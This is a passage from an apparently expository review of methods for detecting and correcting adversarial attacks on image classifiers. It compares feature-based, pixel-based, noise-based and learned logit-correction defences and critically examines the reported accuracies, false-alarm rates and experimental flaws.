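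The auxiliary networks were trained without attacked images, but the reported scores still depend on knowing the attack, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of attack, network and dataset. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming cannot do this. The thresholds for some competing methods may also have been poorly chosen. The simplest method, which flags images whose winning class has a low probability, scored an F1 of 0% in several tests, although flagging every image would have scored far higher.

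### Six detectors on the same network

These papers use different networks, attacks and measures, so their figures cannot show which features are best. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, provides a more direct comparison. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacked images came from 16 attacks in a standard software package. Armenta gave six detectors three different descriptions of each image:

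- the penultimate features;
- the activations of all hidden layers joined into one long vector;
- the *knowledge matrix*, which has one row per class and splits that class's logit into contributions from each pixel value and from the network's constants.

The comparison tested an earlier proposal, which Armenta co-wrote, to detect attacks from the knowledge matrix. Every detector learned from clean images only. Besides Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, the comparison included four other methods. K-nearest neighbours measures the distance to the closest clean examples, and a Gaussian mixture describes the clean data as several overlapping clusters. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the clean data, and an isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate an image from the rest.

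The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 16 attacks.

| Detector | Penultimate features | All hidden layers | Knowledge matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 91.7% | 20.8% | 63.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.4% | 16.5% | 79.8% |
| Kernel density | 90.9% | 28.9% | 78.8% |
| Gaussian mixture | 84.7% | 17.6% | 37.4% |
| One-class SVM | 51.2% | 35.6% | 55.0% |
| Isolation forest | 85.3% | 17.5% | 51.8% |

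Five of the six detectors worked better on penultimate features than on the knowledge matrix. The sixth, the one-class SVM, was close to guessing on both. Armenta also compared the two descriptions attack by attack, using the best detector for each description on each attack. Penultimate features gave better results on all 16 attacks, averaging 91.8% against 79.8%. Using Mahalanobis distance for every attack would have lowered the 91.8% by only 0.1 points, so a defender would have gained almost nothing from knowing which detector suited which attack.

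The knowledge matrix contains many more numbers than the penultimate features, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Armenta checked this by compressing both to the same number of dimensions before computing Mahalanobis distances. The penultimate features still did better at every size up to 512, with 92.5% against 81.7% at 16 dimensions.

The scores for all hidden layers are well below 50%, so attacked images usually looked more typical than clean ones, the opposite of what the detectors assumed. Reversing the k-nearest-neighbours ranking would give 83.5%, but a defender with only clean images could not know to reverse it.

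Earlier layers may still help. The method of Lee and colleagues, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, scored 93.7%, more than any detector in the table. But it was also trained separately on examples of each attack, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra layers.

The comparison also covers only one small network of an old design and one dataset of tiny images, and the attackers were uninformed. Logits were not among the descriptions, so it does not measure how much detectability is lost between the penultimate features and the class scores. Armenta also notes that the individual score files no longer exist, so only the summary tables remain. Within these limits, the comparison is good evidence that a simple distance measure on the penultimate features, fitted without any attacked images, can detect a wide range of ordinary attacks.

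### Detecting attacks without looking inside the network

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, ignored the classifier altogether. They described each image by 51 statistics that anyone could calculate from its pixels:

- nine describe its spatial frequencies, such as how much of the image consists of fine detail;
- 39 describe brightness gradients, including a 36-part histogram of their directions;
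- two describe edges and texture;
- one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

They then trained three standard classifiers to separate clean images from attacked ones. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The best classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. When trained and tested on the same attack, it was right at least 99.5% of the time. When tested on an attack it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy averaged about 95% and its AUROC 99.4%.

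The difference between those two averages matters in practice. A small neural network trained on C&W had an AUROC of 99.2% on DAmageNet but an accuracy of 86.2%. It ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from C&W was wrong for DAmageNet. A defender facing an unknown attack would have no attacked images for adjusting the threshold.

Yang and colleagues also present a proof that a linear rule can separate clean from attacked images, but the proof constructs a separate rule for each pair of an image and its attacked version. Such a rule exists for any two different points, so the proof doesn't show that a single rule works for all images. The experiments are better evidence, if the clean and attacked images were resized and compressed the same way. Otherwise the classifiers could partly be detecting differences in processing.

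These results suggest that final-layer features are convenient for detecting attacks but not necessary. In principle they can't be necessary, because the network computes them from the image, so any evidence of an attack in the features must come from the pixels. FeatureLens shows that the evidence in the pixels is also easy to find for several common attacks. In experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, a detector that tested how well a small network could rebuild the image averaged an F1 of 88.9%, only 1.2 points below the best feature-based method.

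Features still have an advantage in judging whether a change to an image affects the classifier. Pixel statistics respond to the change itself, so they may also flag a grainy or sharpened photograph. Roth and colleagues found that attacks move penultimate features, which reflect the effect on the classifier, much more than random noise of the same size does. A fair comparison would need to include noisy but harmless images among the clean ones, as Feinman and colleagues did, and test both detectors on the same attacks.

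Detection from pixel statistics is also likely to become less accurate as attacks get smaller. Yang and colleagues tested their detector on images designed to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Its accuracy was 98.2% when the size of the change was unlimited and 86.8% when it was limited to 16/255. But a pixel-based detector can stay the same when the classifier changes, while a feature-based one generally needs refitting.

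### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most of these experiments, attacked images made up a large share of the test set, often half. Real attacks may be much rarer, and most alarms can then be false, as in the earlier example of 100,000 images. If a share π of inputs is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take the same share of attacks as in that example, one input in 1,000, and a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, it catches 990 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 clean inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

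That detector is better than most of those above. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to an AUROC of 99.95%. Under the same assumption, Layer Regression, with its ImageNet average of 98.2%, would catch about 74% of attacks at that false positive rate, and Mahalanobis distance, with 91.7% in Armenta's comparison, would catch about 36%. Real scores may not follow such curves, so these figures are only a rough indication of how many attacks a detector with a high AUROC can miss.

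Small test sets also make very low false positive rates hard to measure. Yang and colleagues tested each attack on at most about 1,000 clean images, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean only about one wrongly flagged image.

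## Detecting and undoing attacks by hand-written rules

Li and colleagues asserted the second premise without testing it. They examined only one statistic, the mean logit, and did not build a rule to see whether it would fail.

Other researchers have built such rules, and some work very well against uninformed attackers. But the best ones need more than a single list of logits, because they change the image and run it through the network again.

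### Guessing the original class from the ranking

The simplest repairs use only the order of the logits. In the three-class example, choosing the class with the second-highest logit recovered the correct label only after the light push, while choosing the class with the lowest logit worked only after the stronger one. Both rules would also change the label of every clean image, so a defender would have to detect the attack first.

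Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, attacked networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and recorded how often the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes. For a ResNet-50, it was among them for 85.0% of clean images, 82.6% of images after a DeepFool attack and 64.1% after an untargeted FGSM attack. After an FGSM attack that targeted the class the network had considered least likely, the figure was only 0.7%, so a rule that picks from the top few classes would almost never recover the true one.

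The DeepFool figure also overstates how useful the ranking is. The network still ranked the true class first for 42.5% of the DeepFool images, and many of those attacks had probably failed. Among the other images, the true class ranked second to fifth about 70% of the time, so a defender would still have to choose among four candidates.

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only the wrong label. Untargeted attacks tend to push an image into a class that it already resembled. On the ResNet-50, DeepFool ended in the network's original second choice 65.8% of the time. A defender can therefore attack a collection of images, record which original classes lead to each wrong label, and look up the likeliest one when a new attack arrives. (The table weights each image by the probabilities that the network gave its clean version.)

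This lookup found the original class for 18.7% of DeepFool images, 16.3% of untargeted FGSM images and 6.0% of images from the least-likely-class attack. When the attacker chose the target class at random, the lookup succeeded for 0.3% of images, about the same as guessing among the 364 other classes. More confident attacks were harder to reverse. On another network, AlexNet, recovery fell from 15.8% to 8.3% when the untargeted FGSM attack had to give the wrong class a probability above 90%. The wrong label contains some information about the original class, but far too little for a useful correction.

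Li and colleagues tried a simple single-layer corrector that computes each new logit as a weighted sum of the 1,000 old ones. It recovered 41.9% of PGD-attacked ImageNet images, compared with 75.4% for their two-layer network. The corrector is not a hand-written rule, because its weights were learned in training, but a person choosing the weights by hand would be unlikely to do much better. The result is weak evidence about rules based on ranking, because no weighted sum of the logits can identify the second-highest class.

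### Flagging logits that are too high

Some attacks are detectable because they go much further than they need to. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) studied targeted attacks that keep raising the target's logit after the network is already certain of the wrong answer. The softmax probabilities don't show this further rise. In a network with two classes, single-precision arithmetic rounds the winner's probability to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified three attacked versions of a photograph of an arctic fox as a radio, each with a confidence of 1, although their winning logits were very different.

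Ozbulak and colleagues set a threshold for each class c using the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of a set of numbers. They collected the winning logits of the training images that the network correctly assigned to c. If a quarter of these lie below Q_1 and three quarters below Q_3, the threshold is

T_c = Q_3 + k(Q_3 − Q_1),

and the rule flags any image that the network assigns to c with a logit above T_c. For example, if the quartiles are 14 and 18 and k is 3, the threshold is 18 + 3 × 4 = 30. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which helps because the distributions differ considerably between classes and between networks.

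With k = 3, a common choice for finding extreme outliers, the rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of clean images on any of the five networks tested, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it wrongly flagged 0.009%. The rule needs only one threshold per class, one pass over the training set and no attacked images, so it also works for networks with 1,000 logits.

It is much less clear how many attacks the rule catches. Ozbulak and colleagues raised k until the rule flagged no clean images, and report that it then covered 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet. They describe these figures as approximate proportions of the adversarial examples detected, but the figures are not true positive rates. Each is based on only the highest logit that their attacks reached for each class. It gives the share of the range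 up to that maximum that lies above the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and one attack reaches 250, the share is 80%, even if every other attack stops at 40 and goes undetected.

The rule also detects only attacks that produce high logits. DeepFool should rarely do so, because it stops just after crossing the decision boundary. On Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit network, all three attacks lowered the average winning logit, so the rule would probably have missed most of their adversarial examples. Ozbulak and colleagues recommend the rule only as a first check that takes little computation, before a more complex defence, and it seems well suited to that.

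### Adding noise and watching the log-odds

Roth and colleagues designed a test that also uses the image. Suppose the network assigns image x to class y, and let z be any other class. The log-odds of z against y, written f_{y,z}(x), are negative because y won. The defender adds random noise η to the image and measures how much the log-odds change:

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x).

On a clean image the log-odds should rise slightly, as noise makes the network less certain of y. The size of the rise depends on the two classes, because noise may make a cat look more like a dog without making it look more like a lorry. Roth and colleagues therefore calculate the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of this change over clean training images of class y. The test statistic is the standardised change, averaged over many samples of noise:

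s_{y,z}(x) = E_η[(g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}) / σ_{y,z}].

Each pair of classes has a threshold τ_{y,z}. The test flags the image if s_{y,z}(x) reaches its threshold for at least one class z. The corrected label is

G(x) = argmax_z [s_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}],

where the value for z = y is set to 0. In words, the defender picks the class whose score is furthest above its threshold, and keeps the label y if no class reaches its threshold.

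Suppose an attack has made the network classify a dog as a cat. The log-odds of dog against cat are −4, and adding noise raises them to −1 on average, a change of 3. If the same noise raises these log-odds by 0.5 on average for clean images of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score for dog is (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5. With a threshold of 2, the test flags the image and corrects the label to "dog", unless another class exceeds its own threshold by more.

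The network can still rank cat above dog on the noisy image, as it does here. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, noise raised the average probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the highest. Adding noise and reading the new label would therefore often fail to recover the original class, but the test needs only the direction of the change.

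### The cone around an attacked image

The test works if noise affects attacked images differently from clean ones. To see why it might, Roth and colleagues moved attacked images along the direction of the attack and sideways, in random directions at right angles to it. They mapped how the probability of the original class changed. The attacked image lay in a narrow, cone-shaped region with the original class on either side, so a sideways step raised that class's probability.

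Random noise in an image with thousands of pixel values is almost entirely sideways in this sense, so it tends to move an attacked image out of the cone and back towards its original class. A clean image has no such cone around it, and noise does not push it consistently towards any one class.

Morimoto and colleagues found evidence of a similar shape with a simpler method. They added noise of a fixed ℓ2 size to each attacked image 25 times and took the most common label. With noise of size 1, this vote recovered the original class for 98.8% of ImageNet images attacked with BIM and 97.3% of those attacked with DeepFool. If the boundary near an attacked image were flat, noise would leave the image on the wrong side about half the time, so the vote's success suggests that the original class surrounds the image.

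This seems to contradict the finding that noise alone does not restore the label, but the attacks differed. Most of those by Morimoto and colleagues ended very close to the boundary, where a small sideways step is enough to cross it. The size of the noise also mattered a lot. At 0.01, the vote recovered only 32.4% of the BIM images.

### How well the noise test works

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of attacked images on a WideResNet (a wide version of ResNet), at a false positive rate of 0.2%. On two smaller networks it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, at false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, about a third of the alarms on the WideResNet would be real, a far higher share than for the detector with a 1% false positive rate in the previous section.

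Running PGD for longer did not help the attacker, since detection and correction rates barely changed between 10 and 1,000 steps. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but they also fooled the network less often, so accuracy after correction stayed roughly constant.

For correction, Roth and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, corrected | PGD, no defence | PGD, corrected |
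|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 92.7% |
| Seven-layer network | 93.8% | 93.6% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| Four-layer network | 73.5% | 71.0% | 14.5% | 67.6% |

These excellent results come from combining a hand-written statistic with a small learned corrector. Once the test has flagged an image, a logistic regression chooses the new label based on the scores for all the other classes. Each predicted class has its own regression, trained on PGD-attacked images. Roth and colleagues found that this worked better than the correction formula, especially when several scores were far above their thresholds. The results therefore do not show how well the formula would work on its own.

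The method also worked on attacks that the regressions were not trained on, though less well on C&W. On the seven-layer network, it corrected 92.9% of images attacked by a version of PGD that limits the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. It corrected 77.9% of images attacked by C&W, and the false positive rate rose to 4.8%.

### What the noise test requires

Each ordered pair of classes needs its own threshold, mean and standard deviation, so the number of each grows with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and ImageNet has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000. A person wrote the form of the rule, but nobody could set its numbers by hand.

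More thresholds also create more chances for a false alarm. If a clean CIFAR-10 image had an independent 1% chance of exceeding each of its nine thresholds, about 8.6% of clean images would trigger an alarm. With the 999 thresholds that apply to an ImageNet image, almost all clean images would. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% would then require a chance of about one in 100,000 per threshold, which is hard to estimate from ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training images per class.

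Li and colleagues' worry about 1,000 logits is therefore partly justified. But the scores for different classes are likely to rise and fall together, which reduces the problem, and the ImageNet results show that the test can detect attacks with 1,000 classes. Correction remains untested at that scale, because Roth and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10 to save computation.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues made 256 noisy copies of each image for every type and strength of noise, then took a majority vote across the types and strengths. Using fewer copies and only the best combination of type and strength made the test about ten times faster without a large loss of performance, but the network still has to process many images to classify one.

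The test also depends partly on attacked images, although Roth and colleagues describe it as independent of the attack. The statistic needs only clean images, but they chose the thresholds using a mixture of clean and attacked images, to catch as many attacks as possible at a given false positive rate. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) tested the method independently and found that it did well on MNIST but not on every dataset and attack.

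*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) measures how far random noise moves an image's features in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Under weak noise, the features of PGD-attacked images moved slightly less than those of clean images, which the paper calls "false stability". Under strong noise, they moved much more. The paper proposes a rule based on the weak-noise effect, which makes a further change to the image, meant to counter the attack, only if the features move less than a single threshold.

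*Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that weak noise doesn't reliably separate clean images from attacked ones, and that stronger noise separates them much better. It also finds that clean and attacked images respond to noise similarly when the network has been adversarially trained, which makes noise-based defences less effective. This agrees with the evidence in an earlier section that adversarial training removes much of the trace.

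### Attacking the image again

Morimoto and colleagues correct an image by attacking it a second time. Their method has no thresholds and needs no training. It starts from an image that a separate detector has flagged, and works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label that the network currently gives the image.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that makes this label less likely.
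3. Stop when the label changes, and use the new label as the correction.

An efficient attack uses the smallest change δ that works, so the attacked image x + δ lies just past the boundary of its original class, and shrinking δ slightly would bring it back. The defender doesn't know δ but can attack the image a second time, using the gradient of the wrong label's loss. This gradient points back toward the original class if the network is roughly linear near the image and only two classes are in contention. The second attack doesn't have to reverse the first exactly, as long as the image enters the original class before any other.

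Morimoto and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images for each combination of attack and dataset. The network had classified every image correctly before the attack, and every attack had succeeded. The attacks included JSMA, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change; LocalSearch, which also changes a few pixels but uses only the network's output probabilities; and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label. The table gives the share of ImageNet images whose original label the method recovered with an FGSM-style second attack. In the targeted columns, the attacker aimed for the class that the network had ranked second, third, fourth or fifth on the clean image.

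| First attack | Untargeted | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.6% | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.1% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| C&W | 99.4% | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 99.9% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| LocalSearch | 98.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
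| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |

Recovery was also above 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for all seven untargeted attacks. Switching the second attack to BIM or DeepFool made little difference, so the defender does not have to know which attack the adversary used.

Recovery from targeted attacks fell as the attacker aimed for lower-ranked classes. It fell most sharply for FGSM, which moves the image in a single straight line and can carry it far past the boundary. Plots of some failures showed a third class between the wrong class and the original one, so the second attack stopped there. The same would happen to the heavily attacked image in the three-class example, where C is closer than A. Even the fifth-ranked of 1,000 classes is a fairly plausible label for an image. A target chosen at random would usually rank far lower, and the trend in the table suggests that recovery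 would then be even worse.

The high recovery rates also depend on how close to the decision boundary the attacks stopped. BIM changed the ImageNet images by an average ℓ2 size of only 0.235, about a hundredth of the size of a full change of 16/255 to every pixel value. A second BIM attack then reversed the label with a change of about 0.001. Untargeted HopSkipJump made changes about 100 times larger than BIM's, but it searches along the boundary, so its images also end up close to it, and the method still recovered 99.7% of them. PGD, as Li and colleagues and Roth and colleagues ran it, keeps going until it has used its allowance, and the experiments do not show whether a second attack would reverse it.

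The method also mislabels clean images that the detector wrongly flags as attacked. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with a detector that measures how hard it is to change an image's label by attacking it. On ImageNet, one version of the combination labelled 98.0% of attacked images correctly, but only 87.6% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a different version labelled 96.4% of clean images correctly, but only about 74% of attacked ones. If attacks are rare, a defence that mislabels 12% of clean images does more harm than good.

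### A designed test against a trained network

The results so far come from different attacks and networks, so they cannot show whether a learned method would have done better. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, compared a hand-written rule directly with a learned detector. They ran the noise test of Roth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images attacked by a targeted version of PGD. They also trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to tell clean from attacked images. Its inputs were the image's ten logits and the ten logits averaged over noisy copies of the image.

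The table gives the share of attacks each method caught at a 1% false positive rate. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, in steps of the usual 255-step brightness scale.

| Noise level | Designed test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 38.2% | 97.8% |
| 13 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 128 | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| 1,275 | 96.9% | 98.1% |

The trained network was far better with the smallest amount of noise. The gap nearly closed with more noise, although the network still missed fewer attacks. These attackers were uninformed. Hosseini and colleagues also built an informed attack, described in a later section, that defeats both detectors.

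The large gap at low noise supports the second premise, but the two methods used different information. The designed test measures only the change in the log-odds, so anything unusual about the logits before the noise cancels out. The trained network also received those original logits. The attack was set to make the wrong class lead by up to 50, which produces the kind of extreme logit that the interquartile rule is meant to detect. Combining that rule with the noise test might have closed much of the gap without training a network, but Hosseini and colleagues did not try this.

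The result at the highest noise level supports the same conclusion. The designed test still caught 96.9% of the attacks, even though noise that strong turns more than nine in ten pixel values fully dark or fully bright and leaves almost nothing of the original image. The average logits of the noisy copies must then be nearly the same for every image, so the change in log-odds mostly reflects how far the winning class led before the noise. The test had therefore probably become a rule about a single list of logits, the kind of rule that Li and colleagues expected to be difficult to write. However, it only had to detect very confident attacks, not correct them.

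## Learning to correct logits from attacked examples

Correction is harder than detection, and Li and colleagues attempted it using only one list of logits per image. Their corrector recovers most of the correct labels lost to PGD on ImageNet and only slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. But on one network, accuracy after attack and correction is well above accuracy on clean images. This is suspicious because it suggests that the attack itself added information about the correct labels.

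### Building the corrector

The method needs a finished classifier, an attack, and a large set of labelled images. In the main experiment these are a ResNet-50, PGD, and the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. It works as follows:

1. Attack every training image once. PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.
2. Run the clean and attacked versions of each image through the classifier, and store both lists of 1,000 logits. The classifier itself never changes.
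3. Draw images in batches of 256. For each image, use the clean logits with probability 0.3 and the attacked logits otherwise.
4. Train a second network, the corrector, to output the image's label from whichever list it receives.

The corrector computes

g(z) = W_2 max(0, W_1 z + b_1) + b_2,

where z is the list of logits. W_1 turns the 1,000 logits into 10,000 hidden values, the maximum replaces negative values with zero, and W_2 turns the result into 1,000 corrected logits. The class with the largest corrected logit is the new label. The two tables of weights hold 20 million numbers, a lot for a network with such a small input. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on attacked images fell sharply with fewer hidden units, and also fell when they added more layers.

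This training takes much less compute than adversarial training, which requires new attacks as the classifier changes. In this method, the defender attacks each image once and reuses the stored logits for all 50 passes through the data.

The training data includes clean samples to keep the corrector from changing labels that are already right. PGD makes the leading class wrong almost every time, so a corrector trained only on attacked logits could learn to always reject the leading class, and would then relabel clean images too. With both kinds of samples in the training data, the corrector has to learn to treat logits differently depending on whether they look attacked.

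The 30% share of clean samples also builds in an assumption about how common attacks are. If a list of logits fits a clean image and an attacked one equally well, the corrector has learned to put the odds of an attack at 7 to 3. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the right odds would be 1 to 999. A larger share of clean samples would probably protect more clean labels and recover fewer attacked ones, but Li and colleagues report results only for 30%.

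The stated goal is to recover the classifier's original prediction, but the algorithm trains the corrector on the dataset's labels. A label differs from the original prediction whenever the classifier misclassified the clean image.

### Why a weighted sum is not enough

A single-layer corrector recovered only 41.9% of PGD-attacked images, while the two-layer version recovered 75.4%. The three-class example shows why a weighted sum of the logits works poorly. In it, a heavy attack moves a clean image of A deep into class B, and another moves a clean image of B deep into class A. The logit of C is −3 for all four images, clean and attacked.

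| Image | Logit of A | Logit of B | Lead of A over B | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attacked | −4 | 7 | −11 | A |
| B, clean | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |
| A, clean | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| B, attacked | 7 | −4 | 11 | B |

Down the table, the lead of A grows steadily while the right answer switches three times. In a single-layer corrector, the preference for A over B is a weighted sum of the logits plus a constant. Across these four images, that preference can only rise or fall steadily with the lead, so the corrector switches answers at most once and gets at least one image wrong. A hidden unit can stay at zero until the lead passes a threshold, so a corrector with a few such units can keep A when its lead is small and reject it when the lead is large.

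A weighted sum has more values to combine in a real list of 1,000 logits, which is presumably why the single layer did as well as it did. Both recovery rates come from 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. Extra weights cannot explain it on their own either, because two linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one. The comparison covers one network and one attack, but it is good evidence that a linear correction is not enough.

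### How much accuracy comes back

Li and colleagues trained a separate corrector for each of three networks and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, corrected | PGD, no defence | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

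Under PGD, all three networks give almost no correct answers. Correction brings VGG-16 back to within about six points of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 to within about four. It also lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.05 points for VGG-16 and about 2.3 points for the other two networks. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to clean images that the corrector mistakes for attacked ones.

They then compared four attacks on ResNet-50, with a separate corrector for each. The test set was smaller, with one image per class, and ResNet-50 classified every clean image in it correctly.

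| Attack | Clean, corrected | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.5% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| MIM | 96.3% | 0.1% | 87.8% |
| DeepFool | 97.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| C&W | 82.8% | 0.0% | 66.8% |

Each row shows results on the attack the corrector was trained on. Results on other attacks are often much worse, as the next section describes. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the corrector.

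MIM was the easiest attack to correct. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because MIM has no random start and its momentum steadies the updates, so its effects vary less from image to image.

The DeepFool result is less impressive than it looks, because after this attack the original class should usually have the second-highest logit, close to the highest. A simple rule could choose the second-highest class whenever the top two logits nearly tie. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their experiments don't show that a learned correction works better than a hand-written one on this attack.

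It is also unclear how many images the DeepFool corrector was trained on. Li and colleagues say they tested on only 1,000 images mainly because DeepFool is slow, but they also say they kept the training settings unchanged, which would mean running DeepFool on 1.3 million images.

C&W was the hardest attack to correct, and its corrector mislabelled 17.2% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Li and colleagues think that C&W's different objective leaves less regular traces. They also stopped the attack after 25 iterations, while CleverHans, the open-source attack library they used, allows 1,000 by default. According to its documentation, using only a few iterations leads to larger changes to the image. The result may therefore not apply to C&W at full strength, which could be easier or harder to correct.

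### When correction pays

The corrector runs on every input, so a defender pays the cost on clean images all the time and gets the benefit only during attacks. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, L the accuracy lost on clean images and G the accuracy gained on attacked ones. Correction raises overall accuracy when πG > (1 − π)L, which means when

π > L / (L + G).

For ResNet-50 under PGD, L is 76.13 − 73.85 = 2.28 points and G is 72.39 points, so the break-even share is about 3%. For VGG-16, the share is 5.7%. On the 1,000 selected images, it is about 4% for PGD, MIM and DeepFool, and about 20% for C&W.

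Few systems are likely to face attacks on that scale all the time. Suppose a system receives a million images and one in 1,000 is attacked. Correcting the ResNet-50 logits would restore the right label to about 724 attacked images, but about 22,800 fewer clean images would be labeled correctly, or roughly 31 for each attacked image corrected.

Placing a detector before the corrector would reduce the loss on clean images. If the detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of clean images, and only flagged images go to the corrector, that loss cannot exceed one percentage point. The break-even share then falls to at most 1.4%.

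The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. If a label changed by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share for ResNet-50 without a detector falls from 3% to 0.3%. Correction could therefore make sense when attacks are expected to be rare but each would do serious harm.

### Giving the corrector the image as well

A learned correction need not cost anything on clean images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, trained a network to produce a *transition matrix* for each image. Its entry T_ij estimates the probability that the true class is j, given that the classifier's label is i. The corrected probability of class j is

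p'_j = Σ_i T_ij p_i,

where p_i is the classifier's own probability for class i.

Suppose the classifier gives an attacked picture of a dog probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. If the matrix assigns "dog" a probability of 0.8 when the classifier predicts "cat" and 1 when it predicts "dog", the corrected probability of dog is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 whose weights they kept fixed. They trained the transition network on PGD attacks that targeted only the classifier. Accuracy under a longer PGD attack rose from 0.00% to 81.07%, and it was at least 77.8% under each of four other attacks. Clean accuracy changed little, from 88.98% to 89.01%, so on these figures correction is worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

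However, the transition network is itself a full ResNet-18, and it takes the image as input rather than the logits. If it makes every row of the matrix the same, the classifier's output no longer affects the result, and the transition network becomes a second classifier. Attacks aimed at the first classifier might have little effect on a second one trained on them. The result therefore shows that a learned defence can recover the labels when it has the image, but it doesn't show that the traces in the final layer are enough. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same attacked images would have been a useful comparison.

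### More accurate after the attack than before

The strangest result that Li and colleagues report is 88.29% accuracy for DenseNet-121 after correction. A corrector that perfectly undid the attack would return the network's answers on clean images, which are right 74.47% of the time. To reach 88.29%, the corrector must also have found the right label for many images that the network misclassified before the attack. Even if it recovered every image that the network had originally classified correctly, it would still need to fix 54% of the network's original mistakes.

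Something similar seems to have happened with ResNet-50, although its corrected accuracy stays below its clean accuracy. The corrector recovered 75.4% of the selected images, all of which ResNet-50 had classified correctly before the attack. If that rate holds for all such images in the validation set, they contribute 0.7613 × 75.4% = 57.4% to overall accuracy. The other 15 points of the reported 72.39% must come from the 23.87% of images that ResNet-50 misclassified before the attack, so the corrector must have labelled about 63% of those correctly after it.

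This is inferred from a sample, and Li and colleagues did not measure it. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 54% to 71%, and the selected images may not be typical. Li and colleagues describe them as images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, but DenseNet-121 also classified all 1,000 correctly, which suggests they are easier than average. If easy images are also easier to recover, the true figure would be above 63%.

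By the same calculation, the corrector fixed only about 2% of ResNet-50's mistakes on unattacked images. A low figure is expected, since the corrector mostly leaves clean logits alone. But it is hard to see why an attack meant to cause errors would make existing errors so much easier to fix unless the attack added information about the right answer.

### How an attack can give away the label

An untargeted attack needs a label to move away from. If that label is the true one, the attack can mark it in the logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k is

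p_k for every class other than y, and p_y − 1 for class y,

where y is the label given to the attack. Only the derivative for y is negative. An attacker who could raise the loss by changing the logits directly would therefore push every other logit up and push only y's logit down. Real attacks change pixels, so they do this only roughly, but a corrector could still learn to look for a class whose logit is unusually low.

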